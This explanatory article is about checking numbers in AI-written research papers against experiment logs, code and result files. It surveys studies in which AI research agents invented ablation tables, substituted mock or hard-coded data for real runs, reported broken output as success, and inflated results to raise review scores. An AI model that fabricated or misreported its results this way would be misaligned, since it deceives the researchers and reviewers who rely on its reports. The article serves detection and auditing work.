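# Checking the numbers in AI-written research papers against the experiment logs

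## What is compared, and what can be wrong with a reported number

An AI scientist system is software that plans experiments, runs them and writes a paper about them with little or no human help. It is built on language models, which are programs that learn to continue text. Many of these systems work in machine learning and neighbouring fields, where the experiment is itself a computer program and each run can leave files behind. These files make up the record, which consists of console logs, result files, settings files and, if it was kept, the transcript of the system's actions. A numerical claim is a number in the paper together with the quantity the paper assigns to it. To check a claim, an auditor (a program or another language model) searches the record for the result that the number should be based on.

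Some AI-written papers can already pass for ordinary ones. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three machine-written manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. Peer reviewers ordinarily see only the manuscript, not the files behind it.

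### From idea to manuscript

The system in that experiment, The AI Scientist, comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university groups. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version in enough detail to trace a number from the experiment to the paper.

A person first supplies a template, which is a short program that trains a small model and measures how well it does. The template's result is the baseline that a new method has to beat. The language model then proposes ideas and writes each one up in a structured format, with a title, an experiment plan and its own ratings of novelty and feasibility. An auditor can later use the plan to see what the system meant to measure before it had any results.

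Next a coding assistant changes the program and the system executes it, with a numbered output folder for each of up to five experiments. A folder can hold several runs, each a single execution with fixed settings, such as training one model from one random seed (the starting number for the program's random choices). When the program crashes or exceeds its time limit, the assistant receives the error message and can try up to four times to fix the program. Lu and colleagues kept a copy of every file as it stood when the system executed it, so a reader can match a result to the code that produced it.

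After each experiment, the language model receives the results and writes notes on them in the style of a lab journal. Later it edits a plotting script and adds a description of each figure to the notes file. It writes the manuscript last, filling in a blank conference template section by section from the notes and plots. An automated reviewer then scores the text of the finished PDF.

The later version that Yamada and colleagues describe does not need the template. It writes its own starting program, then searches a tree of variants by running several versions, keeping the best and branching from there again. The search moves from a first working version through tuning to the main experiments, and ends with ablations, which are repeat runs with one component removed to measure its contribution. This search produces many scores for almost the same quantity, and most of them are wrong for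 any given cell of the paper's table. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system with no purpose-built control code, in which the records that allow re-computation count as part of the product.

Outsiders often get much less than this. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of systems had released code, but only 38% had released seeds and traces. Without them, outsiders can't repeat the runs, and an auditor may have little to search.

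In one transcript from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers to recent scientific work, the agent runs a script over its own files at step 794. The script looks for a log file for every experiment in the paper, reads a pass flag from selected logs, and searches text and code for leftover markers such as "TBD" and "PLACEHOLDER". These checks are sensible, but none of them compares a number in the paper with a number in a log. The script also counts a log without the flag as a pass.

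### Why the writing step is the weak point

A language model writes numbers the same way it writes words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and usually picks one of the likelier ones. If the notes it is given contain a mean accuracy of 0.814, it is very likely to write "81.4" in the matching table cell. If the notes contain nothing for that cell, it is still likely to write a number of about the right size, because table cells in papers usually contain numbers. Nothing in this process requires the number to come from a run. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which presents a system with safeguards against this, attributes both invented results and invented citations to the model producing plausible content with no grounding in evidence.

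In The AI Scientist, a result passes through the language model twice, from the result file into the notes and from the notes into the paper. As a safeguard, the prompt for the writing step told the model to use only real experimental results. Lu and colleagues compared the main table of one generated paper with the logs and found an exact match, including rounding. However, an earlier prompt that demanded ablation studies had sometimes led the model to write a whole table of results for experiments that were never run. Such an instruction makes false numbers less likely, but it doesn't help a reader identify any that remain.

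### Traceable, misattributed, absent, contradicted

In this invented example, a system tries a new way of training an image classifier. It trains one model from each of three seeds and tests all three on the same 500 images. Their accuracies are 0.812, 0.824 and 0.806, and the program writes these to a result file with their mean, 0.814. The baseline, also trained from three seeds, averages 0.791. The paper reports accuracies as percentages. In the table below, the three values for mean accuracy are alternatives for the same cell in the paper's table, and the ablation is a separate row in that table.

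| Entry in the paper | What the record holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New method, mean accuracy: 81.4 | 0.814, as the mean of three seeds | Traceable |
| New method, mean accuracy: 82.4 | 0.824, as the score of one seed; the mean is 0.814 | Misattributed and contradicted |
| New method, mean accuracy: 86.0 | No such value; the mean is 0.814 | Absent and contradicted |
| Ablation, mean accuracy: 80.2 | No such value, and no run of this variant | Absent |

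A claim is traceable when the record contains its value for the quantity the paper describes, allowing for rounding and conversion from fractions to percentages. It is misattributed, or "wrong-source", when the value appears in the record only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. The 82.4 is misattributed because it is the best of three scores but is reported as their average, which overstates the method's result by one percentage point. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled a sample of claims from agent-written papers and found the same error, along with standard deviations reported as means and baseline scores reported as the new method's.

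A claim is contradicted when the record holds a different value for the same quantity. A claim can receive this verdict along with others. For example, 82.4 and 86.0 both conflict with the recorded mean. The ablation figure is not contradicted, because no run measured that quantity. It may still mislead a reader more than the inflated mean does, because it implies that an experiment took place.

An absent value appears nowhere in the available record. The record alone rarely shows whether such a value was fabricated, because a later run may have overwritten the file, or the system may have computed the value while writing and never saved it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use the label "not found" only to mean that a value is absent, not that it was fabricated. A value may also be absent because it was calculated from stored values. If the invented paper claims an improvement of 2.3 points over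 the baseline, no file contains 0.023, but subtracting 0.791 from 0.814 gives exactly that. An auditor needs to recompute differences as well as search for stored values to find the support for this claim.

The verdicts describe how a value relates to the record, not how it got into the paper. If the model had made up 79.1 for the ablation instead of 80.2, a search would find 0.791, the baseline's score, and the claim would count as misattributed even though the model copied nothing.

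A placeholder is a made-up value that a person or program puts in the code or the paper to stand in for a real result, and that is never replaced. A placeholder that looks like an accuracy is harder to search for than the marker "TBD".

Hard-coded and simulated results are even harder to detect because the log itself contains the false value. If the program for the ablation sets the accuracy to 0.802, or draws that value at random from a plausible range, and then prints it, the paper's 80.2 will match the log for the right experiment and metric, even though no model was tested. A checker can discover this only by reading the code.

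The word "fabrication" is applied to several of these cases. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reserve it for numbers that no run ever produced, and they object that commentary on agent-written papers tends to use it for integrity failures in general. The difference matters in practice because a search for invented numbers will miss the 82.4. Under either usage, calling a number fabricated does not establish intent.

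A number can also be traceable to the logs while the sentence around it is wrong. In one AI-generated paper that Lu and colleagues examined, an error measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the text described this as a 3.3% improvement.

### What older checks can and cannot do

Automatic checks on reported numbers existed long before AI-written papers, but they worked without experiment logs. The best-known, statcheck, relies on a redundancy in how psychologists report statistical tests. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and it can be calculated from the reported test statistic and degrees of freedom. Statcheck converts an article to plain text, extracts every test in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recomputes the p-value and compares it with the printed one. To allow for rounding, it treats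 a printed test statistic of 2.0 as anything from 1.95 to 2.05 and accepts any p-value that fits that range.

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) applied statcheck to 30,717 articles. The program found 258,105 readable results in 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and 12.9% contained a gross inconsistency, where the recomputed p-value fell on the other side of the usual significance threshold. So human authors often misreport numbers. But statcheck generally skips tables, and in a comparison with 49 hand-checked articles it picked up 67.5% of the results that people had extracted. It also cannot determine which number is wrong. If an author types a test statistic of 1.203 where the analysis gave 12.03, statcheck flags a gross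 inconsistency even though the p-value is correct.

GRIM, short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, uses only arithmetic to check whether a reported mean is possible. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, their answers add up to a whole number, and the mean is that total divided by 20. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and 70 gives 3.50, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible. The test requires whole-number observations and a known sample size, according to *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary that has not been peer reviewed.

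Neither test would catch a wrong number in the invented example. A table of accuracies contains no test statistic, so statcheck has nothing to recompute. GRIM applies in principle, since each image counts as either right or wrong, but here it would pass any percentage with one decimal, including both 82.4 and 86.0. Three runs on 500 images give 1,500 answers, so the possible means are less than 0.07 percentage points apart.

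Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that conventional publishing does not make the output of the runs available, so consistency checks can only compare a paper with itself. Making these checks more precise would not help, because a number can be arithmetically possible and agree with every other number in the paper even if no one measured it.

### Precision, recall and kappa

Even with the record, an auditor will make mistakes, and the usual measures of those mistakes depend on which verdict counts as positive. In another invented example, a paper has 100 numerical claims, and a careful human reader finds 80 traceable and 20 not. An auditor flags 25 claims as not traceable, and 15 of those flags are right.

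Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the auditor finds. If "not traceable" is the positive verdict, 15 of the auditor's 25 positive verdicts are right, so precision is 60%, and it finds 15 of the 20 untraceable claims, so recall is 75%. If "traceable" is the positive verdict, the same verdicts give a precision of 93% (70 of the 75 claims it passed are traceable) and a recall of 88% (it passed 70 of the 80 traceable claims). A precision figure is therefore close to meaningless without a statement of what counts as positive, and papers on this subject differ in their choice. Alfaqeeh and colleagues count traceable claims as the positive class. For statcheck, the positive verdict is an inconsistency, and *The validity of the tool statcheck* reports a recall (there called sensitivity) between 85.3% and 100%, depending on assumptions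 and settings.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce. It is useful when neither side counts as the truth, as with two people who label the same claims. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share to expect if each side handed out its verdicts at random in its usual proportions. In the example the reader and the auditor agree on 15 flagged and 70 passed claims, so p_o is 0.85. The reader flags 20% of claims and the auditor 25%. By chance they would both flag 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the claims and both pass 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, which makes p_e 0.65. Kappa is then 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57, a good deal less impressive than 85% agreement sounds. An auditor that passed all 100 claims without looking at them would agree with the reader 80% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

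## How invented and mismatched numbers get into AI-written papers

### The first accounts, 2024 and 2025

The most serious errors that the developers of The AI Scientist reported when they presented the system in 2024 were invented ablation tables. The early prompt required ablations that the system had not always run, because its computing budget was limited. The developers described such inventions as rare and reported that instructing the system to use only real results had solved the problem.

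The model also made up details it hadn't been given. In the paper whose main table matched the logs exactly, it named the wrong graphics processors (V100s, when the experiments ran on H100s) and guessed the version of the software library. Another paper contained an invented plot. An auditor that checks only the results table would miss all of this.

Some of the errors involved real numbers. The system had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger. When it changed the metric partway through a project, it sometimes kept comparing new scores with a baseline measured the old way. Both values are in the record, but the difference between them is meaningless. The developers advised readers not to take the scientific content of the papers at face value.

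A few months later, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) described the first detailed outside test that involved running the system. The researchers gave the system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a template that trains a small recommendation model and asked for ways to reduce energy use. Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and several of the finished manuscripts contained hallucinated numerical results. One experiment meant to save energy had higher reported accuracy but used more computation. Some manuscripts still contained template text such as "Conclusions Here", which anyone could see without opening a log.

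Beel and colleagues wrote "several" rather than giving a rate, and they tested only one template with one model. They also found that each paper cost $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human work. With so little money and labour needed, a system can produce papers much faster than people can check them by hand. Among other remedies, they proposed standardised research logs.

Newer models have long since replaced the ones in both accounts. Later studies kept more of the record, so we can tell which step introduced a false number.

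### Mock data in place of real data

An agent may be unable to download or open the dataset its plan calls for. It can keep the program running by generating mock data in the same format. The program then trains a model on the mock data, prints an accuracy and exits without an error.

Synthetic data can be legitimate. One of The AI Scientist's own templates generates arithmetic problems to study how a small network learns them. It becomes a fault when the paper names a real dataset but the program used a made-up one. In the invented example from the previous section, the program might generate 500 artificial images because the real ones are missing. An accuracy of 0.814 on those images would be a genuine measurement and would appear in the log, but it would not be the accuracy on the dataset that the paper names.

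The best-known figure on this problem comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a set of 201 research tasks taken from workshops at three machine learning conferences. For the experimental stage, the researchers picked ten tasks by hand. They gave each one, with a research idea and a proposal, to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten tasks, the reported results were based on synthesised or placeholder data instead of actually running the experiment.

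The claim that coding agents produce "fabricated or invalidated" results in 80% of cases comes from ten tasks, all done by one agent with one model that has since been superseded. Even if the tasks were a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, at 95% confidence. But Chen and colleagues chose the tasks for their suitability, and most concerned trustworthy AI. The 80% is also a share of whole tasks, so it does not measure the share of false numbers in a paper.

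The verdicts came from MLR-Judge, a pair of language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that score research against written criteria and had access to the code and execution logs. Human reviewers found some of the same problems by reading the papers. One objected that a paper gave random sampling a score of 0.65, when it should be close to 0.5. The human reviewers gave the work an average of 4.42 out of 10 for soundness, and the model judges gave it 3.73. Both groups thought the work was weak, but these scores don't confirm each of the eight cases.

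Chen and colleagues link the problem in general to execution failures, such as runtime errors and software dependencies that the agent could not resolve. They do not break the eight down by cause, so it is unclear how many began with a missing dataset and how many with a program that crashed.

### Crashes, time limits and values that stay in

*MLR-Bench* describes a paper that presented simulated results as findings after the coding agent failed to run the experiment. A human reviewer noticed that the paper's R² values were unrealistic. (R² measures how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for, and 1 is a perfect score.) MLR-Judge also rejected the results after inspecting the code. The researchers then read the execution log and found that the agent had generated the results without running the experiment.

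The evidence against the numbers was in the code and in the error that came before them.

A time limit can cause a similar problem more gradually. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to take a research idea through to a paper using six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Code doing the programming and writing. Three of the attempts failed. One of these aimed to build a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. When the training runs timed out, the agent kept simplifying the program until only a basic, standard learning method was left. If a paper had reported that program's score as the planner's, the number would have been traceable to a run of a different method from the one in the title.

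The same team saw agents treat obviously broken output as success. One result was a mean absolute error of exactly zero, which would mean that every prediction was perfect and nearly always points to a bug. Another came from dummy rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a reward signal, and a dummy reward is a placeholder that lets the code run before the real signal exists. The agents described these outputs as a successful validation of the hypothesis. No one had to invent a number, because the program computed a result from the placeholder and the agent reported it.

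The report describes what the team observed but gives no rates. The one successful attempt involved no model training, only sampling answers from existing models and computing statistics on them. The team says this is why the errors in that attempt were recoverable.

### Experiments that exist only in the text

In the cases so far, a program produced the false value. The writing step can also introduce one, as with The AI Scientist's ablation tables, and then nothing in the experiment record corresponds to it.

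*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper by Claude Code about compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. That paper reports an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but the files support only 20 of them. The mismatch is not obvious from the paper, since 87 is an ordinary number of benchmarks. Under the verdicts in the previous section, the sample-size claim is contradicted, and no run supports any result that depends on the other 67 programs.

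Another paper, by Moonshot AI's agent Kimi Code, describes two analyses for which the files contain no code or logs. One concerned how much a model forgets as it adapts to new images, and the other how accurately it identifies the type of change in them.

Chen and colleagues tried to count such cases in a separate analysis, which is easy to confuse with the eight out of ten. It covered complete papers by two systems, each on the same ten tasks. One was The AI Scientist v2, the later version described by Yamada and colleagues, running on OpenAI's o4-mini. The other was their own MLR-Agent, which used o4-mini for ideas and writing and Claude Code for the experiments. They looked for four types of hallucination:

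- faked experimental results, meaning outcomes that the system made up or experiments that it never performed
- hallucinated methodology, such as a paper that describes reinforcement learning when the code contains none
- incorrect citations
- mathematical errors

Two model judges, one from Google and one from Anthropic, first read each paper and listed the types of error they found, with evidence. Human annotators then checked the evidence in both lists. Faked results and hallucinated methodology were the most common types, and each appeared in more than half of the ten tasks for both MLR-Agent and The AI Scientist v2. Almost all the papers by The AI Scientist v2 contained both. Nonexistent citations appeared in half of MLR-Agent's papers, and mathematical errors were uncommon.

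This division of labour saves time. The annotators could remove false alarms, so the final list should have higher precision than the judges' list alone. But they did not search the papers from scratch, so they would not have found false results that both judges missed. The recall is therefore unknown, and the true counts could be higher.

Chen and colleagues suggest that many of the faked results began with infeasible ideas. The system commits to an experiment early, cannot check whether it has enough resources, and still has to produce a paper at the end. That would fit the ablation tables of 2024, where the prompt called for results that the budget had not allowed for.

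AI systems also make ordinary copying errors when writing the paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes Jr. AI Scientist, a University of Tokyo system that starts from an existing paper and tries to improve on its method. The system's writing agent at first received the ablation results as data files. The developers then added a program that converts those files into finished tables. They report that this significantly reduced numerical transcription errors, though they give no figures. Some of the wrong numbers must therefore have been miscopied from files that held the correct values.

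### Revisions that ask for more than the experiments gave

Many systems now review their own drafts. In Jr. AI Scientist, automated reviewers built on GPT-4o assess the draft in the format of a leading conference. They typically comment that the method section is unclear or that important parameter details are missing, and the writing agent revises the text in response. The system runs all its revision steps three times.

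The agent can fix an unclear section by rewriting it. To supply a missing parameter, it needs the value from the settings file, which may not contain it. Rewriting cannot honestly satisfy a request for another experiment, because the experiments are over by this stage and the workflow has no step that sends a reviewer's comment back to them. The agent can leave the criticism unanswered, admit the gap as a limitation, or report a result that no run produced. Only the invented result is likely to satisfy a reviewer that sees just the text.

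Requests of this kind are common. When Miyai and colleagues submitted papers from an earlier version of their system to Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems, the AI reviewers complained of insufficient experiments and no comparison with other methods. The developers agreed, and added that autonomous systems still couldn't choose competing methods and reproduce them accurately. An agent told to resolve that criticism by editing the manuscript would have had no real results to add.

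Some evidence links higher review scores to invented content. Jr. AI Scientist wrote 18 papers, six for each of three starting papers, and a separate reviewing model scored them all. One of the developers, who knew the starting papers well, compared the manuscripts with the code and results and picked the best paper in each group. In one group, the chosen paper scored 6, while others scored 6.25 and 6.50 but contained more hallucinated numbers and claims.

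This comparison shows that a paper's score can rise while its agreement with the record falls, which makes the score a poor target for revision. Miyai and colleagues list the potential for "review-score hacking" among the risks they met during development, along with the difficulty of detecting fabricated descriptions. The comparison involves a handful of papers, and it does not show that the revision step introduced the false numbers, which may have been in the first draft. Miyai and colleagues built the system with Claude Sonnet 4, a May 2025 model that newer ones have replaced.

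### Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code compared

In the largest and most recent of these comparisons, Zhang and colleagues had three coding agents do all the work, from the idea to the finished paper, with only short written guidelines for each stage. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for 39 papers per agent and 117 in all.

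Two of the researchers then worked together to review every paper alongside its code, logs and result files. They concentrated on integrity because it can be verified by checking whether a number matches the result file.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers whose results or settings differ from the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Papers with fake references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
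| Papers where the work departed from the plan | 20.5% | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 41.0% | 25.6% | 82.1% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Hours per paper, all stages | 6.8 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 2, 12 and 30 papers out of 39. They include papers whose numbers do not match the result files, papers that describe the settings wrongly (for example, by including a component that is not in the code or a training parameter that differs from the settings file), and papers with both problems. The study's introduction describes the category as papers with wrong numbers, but a paper with a perfect results table and one wrong parameter would also count. The percentages are therefore upper limits on the share of papers in which the inspectors found numbers that differ from the outputs.

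The second row is separate and concerns the bibliography. It includes real works with incorrect details as well as works that do not exist.

One of the Kimi Code papers proposes a way to adapt an image model to new conditions. The agent had hard-coded benchmark statistics into the paper's code, which generated the "measurements" for each run by drawing random values around those constants. The published results matched the constants almost exactly. Zhang and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the code.

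Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on the work. Zhang and colleagues think both are related to its high rate of fabrication, since it did not fully use the time it had for experiments. Codex planned fewer than half as many experiments and often presented its papers as pilot studies, which kept its claims close to what it had done but left 41% of its papers with thin evidence. Eight of its papers departed from the plan, but only two had a mismatch between paper and files, so in at least six cases it changed or dropped something without misreporting the results. These differences in approach are a sensible explanation for why the agents' results differed so much, but the comparison covers only three agents, which also differ in their underlying models and much else.

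More computing power would not obviously solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Codex trials in eight of the areas on much stronger hardware, and the average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They did not repeat the test with Kimi Code, where the mismatches were.

The two researchers who did the inspection reached each verdict jointly and had already seen the automated reviews of the paper, so there are no independent verdicts for calculating a kappa. The three models are the newest in any of the studies here, but all had successors by October 2026. The differences between agents are a better guide to current systems than the percentages, because they show that the rate depends heavily on the agent and on how much it attempts.

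### Does an instruction not to fabricate help?

Explicit instructions have not always prevented invented or mismatched numbers, although the developers of The AI Scientist believed that one had solved their problem. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Code kept generating synthetic results after failed runs even when they had told it not to fabricate any. The guidelines that Zhang and colleagues used required every number in the paper to match the experiment results exactly. If a step could not run, the agent was to save a short file with the reason and move on. Under these guidelines, one agent had mismatches in 2 papers and another in 30.

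The two findings may be compatible, since the instructions address different steps. A rule to report only observed results can stop a writing model from filling an empty table with invented numbers, but not from reporting simulated values already in a result file, because those look like observed results.

### What the transcripts show about awareness

A transcript records what an agent did and in what order. In the case Chen and colleagues traced, the experiment failed and the agent then produced simulated results. This sequence rules out some innocent explanations, such as a later run overwriting a real result. It also suggests that the agent had access to information about the failure when it wrote the substitute code.

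It does not show what the agent was trying to achieve. Chen and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis, that Claude Code had learned to prefer output that looks complete and free of errors. To explain the premature declarations of success, *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* similarly proposes that training on human feedback probably rewards models for being agreeable and helpful, and not for scepticism. Neither team tested its explanation. Zhang and colleagues write that agents may inflate their claims to compensate for weak experiments, but they too are inferring this, from the finished paper and the files.

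It can even be unclear which model's awareness is in question. In the version of MLR-Agent that Chen and colleagues compared with The AI Scientist v2, Claude Code ran the experiments and o4-mini wrote the paper. If Claude Code simulates a result and its report omits this, o4-mini may have no sign that the result is false and describe it as a measurement.

Using a single agent throughout does not fully remove the difficulty. In the four research attempts with Gemini and Claude Code, the agents lost track of earlier decisions and settings during long tasks, and the writing agent did not consult the early files when it wrote the paper. An agent could put in a dummy value on the first day, with a code comment saying to replace it, and later write the paper without that comment in its input. To show that an agent knowingly reported a false number, an investigator would need at least the transcript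 of the writing step, including the model's input, as well as the paper and the result files.

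## Turning the paper into claims and the record into searchable evidence

People found most of the false numbers described so far by comparing a paper with its code and logs. A program that does this needs a list of the paper's numerical claims and a list of the numbers in the record, each labeled with what it measures. Errors in either list affect the rest of the check, because the program can't test a claim it didn't extract or find a result it didn't index.

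Alfaqeeh and colleagues give rules for both lists in their description of their October 2026 checker. The checker contains no language model, so the same files always produce the same output. They built it for papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of follow-up research, whose public release includes each paper's source text and the agent's working directory.

### Reading the paper's source

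Those papers are written in LaTeX, a markup language that a typesetting program turns into a PDF. The LaTeX source is easier to search than the PDF because it marks where each table cell and caption begins and ends.

The main file is often incomplete because `\input` and `\include` pull in text from other files, so the checker first replaces each of these commands with the text it refers to. It also expands numeric macros, which are short names that stand for a value. An agent might define `\meanacc` as 81.4 and then write "a mean accuracy of \meanacc", which contains no digits. Agents frequently insert computed values this way, so skipping this step would miss real results. The checker also removes the bibliography, because its many years and page numbers are not results.

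It extracts every number in the remaining text that has a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent. For each number, it saves the value, the number of decimals, the number of significant digits and whether it is a percentage. The number of decimals determines how closely a stored result has to match.

The checker also stores the context of each number, which it later uses to check whether a matching value belongs to the right result. The context is the surrounding 160 characters (about 25 words) for a number in a sentence, and the row label, column header and caption for a number in a table. In the invented example of the image classifier, the entry for 81.4 would have the row label "New method" and the column header "Mean accuracy".

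### What the extraction rules leave out

The checker leaves whole numbers out of its list of claims because most of them are counts, indices and years, so it misses any errors in them. For example, it would not flag the compiler paper's figure of 87 benchmark programs, although the paper's files supported only 20. The language model that graded *Into the Unknown* found similar errors, including a paper that claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) where the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten seeds where the agent had run nine.

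Alfaqeeh and colleagues also leave out values with only one significant digit because they match too many unrelated numbers. If a paper reports an error rate of 4%, any stored value between 0.035 and 0.045 or between 3.5 and 4.5 would match. A typical record has plenty of timings, losses and settings in those ranges. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes small error rates, round gains such as "5%", and p-values such as 0.03, which can decide whether a paper calls its result significant.

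Extraction also picks up numbers that aren't results. A tolerance of 0.015 or a confidence level of 95% looks like a result, but someone chose it before the experiment. When annotators labelled 256 of the extracted numbers by hand, 45 were settings or extraction errors. They had deliberately over-sampled numbers that the checker had certified, so this isn't an estimate for whole papers. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports similar errors in a system that links each number in its papers to a log line. Most of the mismatches its verifier reported were extraction mistakes. For example, the verifier read "80GB GPU" as an experimental result and turned the subscript k−1 in a formula into the value −1.0.

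A language model can make these distinctions from the meaning of the sentence. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the extraction to a coding agent. The agent records each table value with its row and column headers, then goes through the text of the results section. Under its instructions, it extracts what the experiment produced, such as an accuracy or a loss, and skips what the researchers set, such as the batch size. It accepts whole numbers and numbers in words, such as "eighty-five percent", and keeps one copy of each repeated result.

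These rules also exclude numbers that appear only in the abstract, because the agent reads only the tables, the figures, and the results and experiments sections. The agent also skips claims without a number, such as "near-perfect".

A language model may also miscopy a number or extract one that isn't in the paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) guards against this in its numerics module, which checks the arithmetic between a paper's printed numbers. The extracting model must quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper, including the number exactly as printed. A second agent then reads the number from that passage without seeing the first model's answer.

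The rules for what counts as a claim affect how many claims there are to check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues obtained 14,577 claims from 99 papers, about 147 per paper, and FabScore extracted 6,978 from 144 papers, about 48 per paper. The gap may also reflect differences between the two sets of papers, since the count varies a lot between agents. In the first set, one agent's papers averaged 28 claims and another's averaged 236. Even so, a percentage of false claims means little without the rule for what counted as a claim.

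### Which files count as evidence

A match between the paper and a file is informative only if the number reached the file independently of the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore accept only file types that programs normally write: JSON and JSONL (text formats that store values under named keys), CSV and TSV (plain-text tables), logs, program output and other plain text. They exclude the paper's source, any rendered copy, the agent's code and its notes in Markdown (a simple text-formatting syntax).

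Filtering by file type let some unwanted files through. During the first round of labelling, the team noticed that the index contained text from the agent's own rendered paper and the logs that LaTeX writes when it builds a PDF. A text copy of the paper contains every number in the paper, so each claim would match at least itself. The team removed these files, and the checker's results on the part of the sample reserved for testing did not change.

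Notes cause a less obvious version of the same problem. The AI Scientist writes its papers from such notes. If it copied 0.814 into them as 0.841 and then wrote 84.1 in the paper, the paper would match the notes and both would be wrong. skills.sh's *paper claim audit*, a set of instructions for coding agents, likewise allows only raw results and rules out experiment notes, automatic reviews and human summaries. *ScientistOne* is more permissive, since its verifier compares the paper with a Markdown log. How much that matters depends on whether a program or a language model writes the log.

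Code doesn't count either, though a hard-coded value that the program prints will still get in through the log.

File type is therefore only a rough guide to where a number came from. An agent can write a JSON file by hand, and the checker would index it like any other, but it would skip a genuine result that a script had saved in a Markdown table. It can't read binary files or databases without further work. Size was another obstacle. Of the benchmark's 135 submissions, 16 exceeded the team's 10 GB storage limit, 15 had result files so large that the checker ran out of time, and 2 failed for other reasons.

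### From stored values to labelled entries

The checker turns every number in an evidence file into an entry, with a label taken from the surrounding structure. In a JSON file, the label is the path of keys leading to the value. In a CSV file, it is the column header and the first fields of the row. In a log, it is the line itself. The checker also uses the file's path, so a folder called `baseline` can help identify a value whose own label is vague.

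The table below shows three ways in which the program from the invented example might have saved its mean accuracy.

| File type | Stored text | Label for 0.814 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | `{"new_method": {"accuracy": {"mean": 0.814}}}` | new_method, accuracy, mean |
| CSV | Header `variant,seeds,mean_accuracy`; row `new_method,3,0.814` | mean_accuracy, new_method, 3 |
| Log | `final result: 0.814` | final result |

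The first two labels identify the method, the metric and the statistic, but the log line includes none of these. A person reading that file would have the same difficulty as the checker. Whether an auditor can trace a number therefore depends partly on how the agent named its results before writing the paper.

The checker flags entries as bulk data if they come from JSON arrays of more than 20 numbers, CSV or JSONL files of more than 200 rows, or log lines with more than 10 numbers. For example, a file with the model's confidence on each of 500 test images contains 500 values between 0 and 1, and many will resemble an accuracy by coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that a summary statistic in a paper rarely comes from such a file.

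Sometimes the only source for a number is a bulk data file. Suppose a paper says that the training loss had fallen to 0.213 by step 5,000, and the value comes from a CSV file with one row per step. The checker flags the whole file as bulk data and doesn't use it as support. If 0.213 occurs nowhere else, the checker gives the claim the same verdict as a number that is missing from the record.

### Half a unit of the last decimal

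Papers round their results, so an exact comparison would reject most true claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues count a stored value as a match if it lies within half a unit of the claim's last decimal. If v is the printed value, d its number of decimals and u the stored value, the condition is

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

where λ is 1. If the claim is a percentage, the checker also tries λ = 100, because programs usually save fractions. (The full rule has a minute extra allowance for the way computers store decimals.)

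For a claim of 8.04%, v is 8.04 and d is 2, so the tolerance is 0.005. A stored value of 0.0804 doesn't match directly, but multiplying it by 100 gives 8.04, which does. Any stored fraction from 0.08035 to 0.08045 would also match, as would any stored percentage from 8.035 to 8.045.

The checker can apply the factor of 100 only if the claim is marked as a percentage. Tables often print 81.4 in the cell and put the percent sign in the column header, so if the extractor misses the header, the checker won't match 81.4 with 0.814. The rule also rejects a result that the agent truncated instead of rounding. For example, a stored 0.8148 rounds to 81.5%, so the rule rejects 81.4%.

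A looser tolerance avoids these small problems but lets larger errors through. *ScientistOne* accepts a difference of up to 5% of the value. If the log line held the true mean of 81.4, that tolerance would accept the inflated 82.4 and even the baseline's 79.1. The looser rule is safer there than it would be in a general search, because the verifier compares each claim with only one log line. But many machine learning papers report improvements well below 5%, and in those cases the rule can't distinguish the new method's score from the old one's. The rule in skills.sh's *paper claim audit* is as strict as the half-unit rule, and allows 84.7% to be reported as 85% but not as 85.3%.

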